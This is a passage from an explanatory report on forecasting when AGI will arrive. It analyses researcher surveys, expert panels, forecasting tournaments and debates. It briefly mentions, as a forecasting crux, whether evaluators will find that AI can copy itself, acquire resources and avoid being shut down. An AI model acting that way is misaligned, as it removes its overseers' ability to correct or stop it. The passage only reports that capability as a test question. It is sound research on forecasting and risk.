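Inside-view models give far earlier medians than outside-view models, but the two approaches hardly differ on the chance by 2030. Biological anchors give 8%, and semi-informative priors, Davidson's base-rate method, give 6%. The forecasts diverge later because outside-view models assign a lot of probability to waits of several centuries, in which AGI needs breakthroughs that nobody has yet imagined. Inside-view models have trouble representing such waits because a forecaster needs a path to AGI to build such a model, and someone who sees no path will not publish one. Part of the difference in medians may therefore come from which models people write.

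The models also have more in common than the labels suggest, because each assumes that some trend will continue. Cotra assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, forecasters who use METR's graph assume that horizons will keep doubling, and the AI Futures Project extends trends in uplift and research taste. The group also gives some weight to a cruder trend, the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that this extrapolation is a little silly, since every earlier technology boom levelled off. That objection relies on a base rate, as does any confidence that a trend will continue.

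The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. More precisely, if there is no evidence that a trend is early or late in its life, a trend that has lasted T months has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting x more. METR's faster trend began around the start of 2024, 35 months before the November update, and would have to continue for another 22 months to reach a working year, so its chance of lasting that long is 35/57, or 61%. This is essentially Laplace's rule again, with months of unbroken growth in place of years without AGI. Someone who knows how many chips companies have on order, or how much of their computing already goes to reinforcement learning, can adjust the 61% up or down.

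## What surveys of AI researchers show

Each technical model of AI timelines reflects the judgment of a few authors. Surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of researchers, who do not have to explain their reasoning. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. In its most quoted result, researchers in 2023 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. But when the same survey asked a nearly equivalent question about full automation of labor (FAOL), their answers put the even chance at 2116.

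### How the survey works

Grace's team writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 the conferences were NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added three more and a journal. The 2023 invitations went to about 18,500 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. Each year in the table is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

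| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to its methods *FAQ*. The dates in the table therefore reflect opinion only up to October 2023, well before METR published its first time horizons.

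With a 15% response rate, the respondents may have been unrepresentative. Grace gives several reasons to think this had little effect on the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have come from the AI safety community. One known bias probably made the forecast date slightly too late, because people with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. These checks only compare groups that AI Impacts could identify, so they cannot rule out that, within each group, researchers who expected fast progress were more likely to reply.

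A random half of the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. This date can hide wide disagreement. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 55% and 90%, the mean is 50% and the headline date is 2050.

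The raw answers also need some cleaning. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. The team dropped those answers and recorded "never" as 100 million years.

### The move to earlier dates in 2023

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey added new conferences, but this does not explain the change, since authors from those conferences gave much the same answers as authors from the original two. Among respondents who gave their forecasts as years, the change was also much larger than chance alone would be likely to produce (p = 0.0001).

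Expectations about particular abilities moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks also dated in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later by 2023, even though HLMI, which includes all of them, had moved 14 years earlier. Respondents evidently give an HLMI date without working it out from the abilities HLMI would require. The date looks more like a general impression of how AI is going, which a year of startling news can change quickly.

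In 2019, between the first two rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the organization has kept updating, gives their median as 2059, which fits the flat trend from 2016 to 2022. Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Their aggregate date had moved from 2062 to 2076, in the opposite direction from the 2023 shift. The same people answered both times, so a change in respondents cannot explain the move. But the group was small, and the change was not statistically significant. A small survey can evidently produce a 14-year difference without good evidence that anyone's opinion has changed, so the 13-year move in 2023 is stronger evidence mainly because so many more people answered.

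### How widely researchers differ

The combined forecast doesn't show most of the disagreement among respondents. The next table shows how many years respondents in 2023 thought it would take for each event to have a 50% chance of having happened. It includes only those who answered in years.

| | 15% of respondents said this or less | Median | 15% of respondents said this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
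| HLMI | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| FAOL | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

About one researcher in seven gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and about as many would not have put the chance that high until 2073 or later. The published graphs can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because they show a narrow shaded band around the average curve. The band shows how much the average might have differed with another sample of researchers, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

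Few respondents hold a view close to the average forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). One large group puts the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another puts it near 100%.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

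### Asking for a year or for a probability

A random half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so the two halves should hold the same views, but their median answers differed in 2023.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 10% chance? | 5 | 40 |
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 | 70 |
| How many years until a 90% chance? | 50 | 100 |
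| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who had to state a probability gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues got a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years) from the first group and by 2057 (34 years) from the second. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

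The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022, and for nearly every milestone in the survey. Nobody knows which version is more accurate. Respondents without a firm view probably take some guidance from the numbers in the question, which are years in one version and probabilities in the other.

The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that drew attention in 2023. The shift is still meaningful, because each survey used both versions in the same proportions, and even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore more useful for detecting a change in opinion than for estimating a date.

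### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The definitions give little reason for any gap, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Because the questions were again assigned at random, the gap must come from the questions or how people read them. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention several possibilities.

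One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse would therefore give later dates for FAOL. But this would explain most of the gap only if a great many respondents expected a disruption that sets research back by decades.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before reaching FAOL, respondents had to say when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last AI could replace, and predict when that would happen. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, their own field. FAOL requires AI to be able to replace every occupation, so it cannot come before the date they had just given.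 People answering the HLMI question had no such prompt and may not have thought of the hardest tasks. Asking some people about FAOL without first asking about specific occupations would test this explanation.

People may also read the questions differently. "Occupation" may suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does. Some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasting, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment.

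These explanations could all be partly true. Regardless, someone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' forecast has chosen one of two answers to logically almost identical questions.

### An answer from past progress

The survey also contains something closer to an outside view. Robin Hanson had informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every twenty years, getting all the way there would take 200 years. People presumably know the history of their field better than its future, so asking about past progress looked like a promising way to avoid wishful thinking.

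Grace and colleagues put a similar question to far more people. If someone has worked in an area for T years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in that time, steady progress would cover the rest in T × (1 − f)/f years. For example, if an area covered 20% of the distance in five years, the rest would take 5 × 0.8/0.2 = 20 years. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, slightly shorter than the 24 years researchers gave when asked about HLMI directly.

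Nearly the same method therefore gave about two centuries in Hanson's survey and about two decades in the newer one. Hanson's sample was tiny, and he asked about a period when most areas of AI moved slowly. The newer figure assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been slower. On the other hand, it is an estimate for a typical area of AI, whereas the arrival of HLMI depends on the slowest area. The 19-year figure therefore gives some support to the earlier of the survey's two dates, but it is not conclusive.

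### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depend on how AI Impacts processed the answers. He changed the type of curve, the kind of average and the separate treatment of HLMI and FAOL. The table shows the combined effect of his changes.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
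| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The type of curve fitted to each person's answers hardly affects the combined forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely moved, probably because most of the gamma fits were good enough.

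Taking the median of the probabilities for each year instead of the mean changes the forecast more. Suppose five people put the chance of FAOL by some early year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%, because two confident people pull the mean up. For a much later year they might say 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The mean is then 77% and the median is 95%, because one doubter pulls the mean down. A median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes the combined forecast look more certain. The two curves cross near the middle, so the year with a 50% chance stays about the same. When Adamczewski used the median for HLMI and FAOL separately, he got 50% dates very similar to the original ones.

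He has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and he chose it partly because the alternatives failed. The mean of the years is useless because a few answers of thousands or millions of years dominate it. Among respondents who gave a year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving, the mean wait was 1,310 years and the median was 20. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, fails because many people answered 0% or 100%.

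That leaves combining HLMI and FAOL as the main reason for the new headline date of 2073. Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He argues, partly on practical grounds, that readers will remember one number whatever is published, and that at present they nearly always pick the earlier one. He looked at 20 works citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

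He is right that quoting HLMI alone is misleading, but the 2073 date depends on weighting the two questions equally, and the only reason to do that is that nobody knows which wording is better. If the order of the questions or a misreading distorts the FAOL answers, that question deserves less weight and the date should be earlier. Adding the projection from past progress as a third wording would presumably make it earlier still. His advice to report a range and the disagreement is easier to accept. In his analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the respondents put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

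### How the choice of respondents matters

Surveys of other groups give different dates. In two small surveys from the early 2010s, the median estimate for human-level AI was 2040 among 72 people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among 26 members of the Greek association for AI. Walsh asked the same question in a larger survey from 2017, and the median was 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts and 2039 for non-experts.

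AI Impacts notes that people who work on AGI might expect it too soon, because optimists are more likely to join the field and because of the planning fallacy. They also have the most relevant knowledge, so an early date from them could reflect bias, expertise or both. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide among 25 researchers interviewed, with those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

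The sharpest contrast is with people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) asked attendees by what year they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. Half gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. The latest answer was 2045, two years before the ESPAI date for HLMI.

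The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Their wording was almost the same as the FAOL question's, including the instruction to ignore adoption. Yet the FAOL date is 2116, 83 years later than 2033.

Part of this gap comes from the form of the question. The safety leaders had to name a year, and ESPAI respondents who had to do the same gave medians of 2043 for HLMI and 2093 for FAOL. That leaves a difference of 10 years for HLMI and 60 for FAOL. The safety leaders' target was also easier, because "more than 90%" leaves out the jobs hardest to automate, which "all" includes. AI had also improved for more than two years between the surveys.

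Selection probably explains the rest. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of preventing the disasters it might cause, and is unlikely to attend such a summit. This also helps to explain why the leaders agree so closely. All 59 of their answers fall within 18 years, while the middle 70% of the years that ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI span 43. Many of the leaders also know one another and read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. None of this shows that 2033 is wrong. Safety specialists may have thought about the question much harder than the average conference author has, and surveys can't measure how much of the difference comes from that.

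### Using the dates in a forecast

The surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers think, and they show no consensus that AGI is near or that it is far away. Grace argues that even unreliable guesses are useful for showing this, because people have often wrongly assumed that experts hold a confident view. She adds that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones.

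The dates are much weaker evidence about AI itself. If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, the 2023 survey gives two forecasts for that event that are 69 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by more than 34 years. A larger sample would not help, because averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but the wording of a question pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. Grace and colleagues take the framing effects as a sign that the combined answers are not an accurate guide, and they note that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting.

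The 2023 forecasts are also out of date. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and AI solved one in 2026. Other experts' more recent short-range forecasts were also too slow on the whole, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Researchers' attitudes may have changed too. In 2023, 35% of the ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. In a newer survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though that was a different question. Given these changes, the same people would probably now give earlier dates for HLMI than 2047. How much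 earlier is hard to guess, because their long-range forecasts have not moved in step with their short-range ones in the past.

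## Expert panels, interviews and structured debates

ESPAI surveys a mostly new group of researchers each time and collects their predicted dates but not their reasons. Its results show that experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. Other studies survey the same people repeatedly, interview them at length, or have people with opposing views debate each other.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

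Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed earlier respondents in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They believed they were the first to ask the same people AI forecasting questions twice. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this on a much larger scale. It started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years.

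*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

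Each survey has five or six questions. For some, panellists give the probability of an event, such as AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. For others, they give the values that they think an outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts explain their forecasts in writing and earn up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90.

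Although the panel's answers were careful, its members were not representative of those invited. Only 280 of the about 4,000 candidates on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because weighting can't correct for traits the institute didn't record, and halving the weight of a quarter of the panel cannot move a median very far.

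Murphy and colleagues also found that computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, with few statistically significant differences. Most of the disagreement is therefore within each profession, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by trusting only one profession.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Forecasts from a group can be spread out because each member is unsure or because the members are sure of different things. LEAP can separate the two because its panellists give ranges. The institute fits a curve to each expert's answers and averages the curves into one pooled distribution, whose variance has two parts:

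total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is therefore 225, of which 56% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 44% from disagreement between them.

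Across all the questions with ranges in the first three surveys, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. One question asked what share of American work hours AI would assist in 2030. The median central estimate was 18%. The typical expert's own middle range, 9% to 28%, was about as wide as the range containing the middle half of the experts' central estimates, 9% to 30%.

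This limits what debate can achieve. If a perfect discussion brought every expert to the same central estimate but left each as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall by only about 30%, since √0.49 is 0.7. Equally, someone who adopts one typical expert's range and ignores the others will have a range about 30% narrower than the pooled one. (Murphy and colleagues warn that averaging curves this way does not necessarily give the most accurate forecast, even when every expert is well calibrated.)

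### AGI dates and nine months of revisions

Wave 8 of the LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median year, if that happens, was 2050.

On the same condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, and their median year was 2047. Without the condition, the experts' chances are roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

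The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 appears to reflect the typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. If disagreement added as much variance here as in the first three surveys, the middle half of a pooled forecast would span about 37 years.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first survey, conducted nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The averages below for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times.

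| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In 2025 superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall than experts did. The gap later halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, mainly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. On some questions they came to expect faster progress than the experts. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

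About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so the large revisions nearly cancelled out. Some participants probably changed their answers because they read a vague scale differently the second time. On average, the panel now expects AI to have a slightly larger impact by 2040, but this doesn't show how far the panel's AGI dates moved.

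### Predicting what the panel will say

The AGI question is about when the panel will recognise AGI, which may differ from when AGI arrives. The institute words some questions this way so it can score them later, but an earlier question of this kind caused a mistake.

In the first survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

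In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed why the answers can differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above the panellist's own probability. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the institute used, it is the expected share, 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

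The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the format by arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what other experts will conclude. titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable but wanted panellists to state their own probability as well. That seems right, because a forecast of the panel's votes mixes a panellist's view of AI with their view of the other panellists.

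Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected slower progress had no scenario to choose, and the description may have led others to treat this much progress as the minimum.

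The AGI question asks for the chance that a majority will agree, so it avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and expects most of the panel to deny it until 2050 should answer 2050. The panel might also declare AGI too early, so the direction of the error is unclear.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

LEAP records disagreement but is not designed to reduce it. The institute had tried to reduce disagreement in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then combined the two kinds of team, and finally showed each team another team's arguments.

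Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some questions would not resolve for decades, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, much as LEAP does.

The two groups barely converged, despite months of discussion and some prize money. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Sarma and colleagues see this as a sign that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to transformative events. The result is also compatible with the superforecasters being right and the experts wrong.

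The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Superforecasters' answers to LEAP in 2026 imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2047. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions differ, but it suggests that AI progress over those four years changed superforecasters' views more than the tournament's four months of argument did.

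Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62%. That level of harm is far below extinction, so the result does not show that superforecasters now share the experts' view of extinction risk.

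### The adversarial collaboration

One possible reason the tournament failed is that participants had dozens of questions to answer and little time for one another's arguments about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller study only on AI and published the results in March 2024. Of its 22 participants, 11 were concerned about AI and gave a median 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other 11 were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who gave a median of 0.12%.

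The two sides worked together to find cruxes. In this study, a crux was a question that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would change participants' forecasts about 2100. An example with AGI dates shows how to measure one. Ann gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%, a gap of 40 points. They consider whether AI will complete a month-long research project by 2028:

| | Chance that it will | AGI by 2035 if it does | AGI by 2035 if it does not |
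|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 10% |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, must average to their current forecast. For Ann, 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. The gap will shrink to 25 points if AI completes the project and to 15 if it does not, so this question is an excellent crux.

The participants found no crux nearly as good. One of their best was whether an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own conditional forecasts, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

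The two sides differed more in their longer-run expectations and starting points than in their expectations for the years to 2030, which did not explain most of the gap. The researchers also found little sign that misunderstanding or lack of effort explained it. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence before expecting an exception, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what machines more capable than people would do. This is close to the difference between the outside view and the inside view.

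The sceptics' and the concerned participants' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 may therefore have been about timing.

Both studies were mainly about risk, and a person can expect AGI in five years and still think it will be safe, so the size of the gap does not apply to timelines. The difference in starting points still applies, because it affects any forecast of an unprecedented change. The near-term cruxes are probably less weak for timelines, since events before 2030 should be better evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035 than about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*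 found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so near-term results can count for or against their timelines.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews can bring out reasons that a forecast leaves out. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities.

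Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to complete this path, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and many of them expected choosing to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

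Participants attributed much of the divide to their workplaces. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that they remember decades of broken promises about AI. One participant said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion in academia risked making a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said they had watched progress at first hand and seen earlier objections fail. But strong believers are also more likely to join such companies, which have investors to impress. Both groups therefore have reasons to agree among themselves that are unrelated to whether they are right.

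LEAP found no such divide between its professional groups. Both results can be true, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies. LEAP also covered many aspects of AI, whereas the interviews focused on AI that automates AI research. The interview study is weaker evidence. It was small, and ten of its participants came through personal connections or recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions into categories.

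The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The most common answers were about programming ability, and several people named METR's time horizons. One said reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. By November 2026 the horizon had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and at the recent pace it would pass 40 within about two months. Some of these researchers may soon have the evidence they asked for, though they might object that METR's tasks have checkable answers, unlike most research.

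### RAND's three sources of disagreement

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreement about AGI into three questions. The last column below adds which forecasts each one affects.

| Question | Evidence that would help to settle it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: will larger versions of present methods be enough for AGI? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems | Dates for both AGI and TAI |
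| Diffusion: how fast will capable AI change the economy? | Possibly nothing until far more capable systems meet real obstacles | Dates for TAI, but hardly those for AGI |
| Takeoff: how fast will AI improve once it matches people at key tasks? | How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies | The time from automated research to superintelligence |

Higher benchmark scores will not settle the capability question, because people on both sides expect larger models to achieve them. They disagree about whether models generalise or only recombine their training data, and Sarma and colleagues call designing a test that could distinguish generalisation from recombination an unsolved problem. Some sceptics also think that present systems could not invent the methods that would replace them, in which case automating research would not help.

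AI has not yet had a clear effect on economy-wide productivity. Both sides of the debate about diffusion can cite this fact, since one would expect it if AI spreads slowly, but also in the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, as electricity did.

The three questions help show what two people disagree about. But Sarma and colleagues drew them from published arguments and did not ask forecasters how much each answer would change their views. The adversarial collaboration did ask, and its most promising questions mattered much less than one might have hoped.

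A pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, comes closer to measuring a crux for takeoff. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean tripling the pace. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. It is unclear from the report whose estimates these were, but 18% would be a fall for the experts, so they probably came from the superforecasters or from both groups together. If they were the superforecasters', the condition more than doubled their estimate, but they still thought the speed-up would probably not happen, even with AI that outperforms researchers on such projects.

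### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously helped run Epoch AI, discussed their timelines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Both follow the same research and had access to the same public evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

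Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better AI systems, which find further improvements. To cause an explosion, this loop has to raise efficiency by many factors of ten before it runs out. It might then fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that the loop would continue that far.

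Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly.

Disagreement about a single step can account for the whole gap. To use invented numbers, suppose both men gave an 80% chance that companies will automate AI research in time. If Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance that the loop would then keep going and Erdil gave 25%, their forecasts would be 56% and 20%. More facts about what today's models can do would mostly affect the 80% estimate. The 70% and 25% estimates concern a process that nobody has observed, which helps explain how two well-informed people can agree about the present and still make very different forecasts.

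Erdil and Kokotajlo have held their relative positions for years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo. His timeline was about three times as long as Cotra's, and hers was about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, so Erdil's was about nine times Kokotajlo's. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil still expected AGI to take another three decades. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, about 14 years away, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's timeline has shortened considerably but is still roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo's, though the two forecasts are for different milestones.

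In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes changing his own mind during the same period. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by mid-November he expected it by 2030. He credits three months of debating the question, as well as AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and what that progress implies for AI research. He also cites METR's report on Anthropic, which had come out that month. His case shows that an attentive listener can change a forecast substantially in a few months, but we can't tell from it how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the news.

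## Recent AI forecasts scored against events

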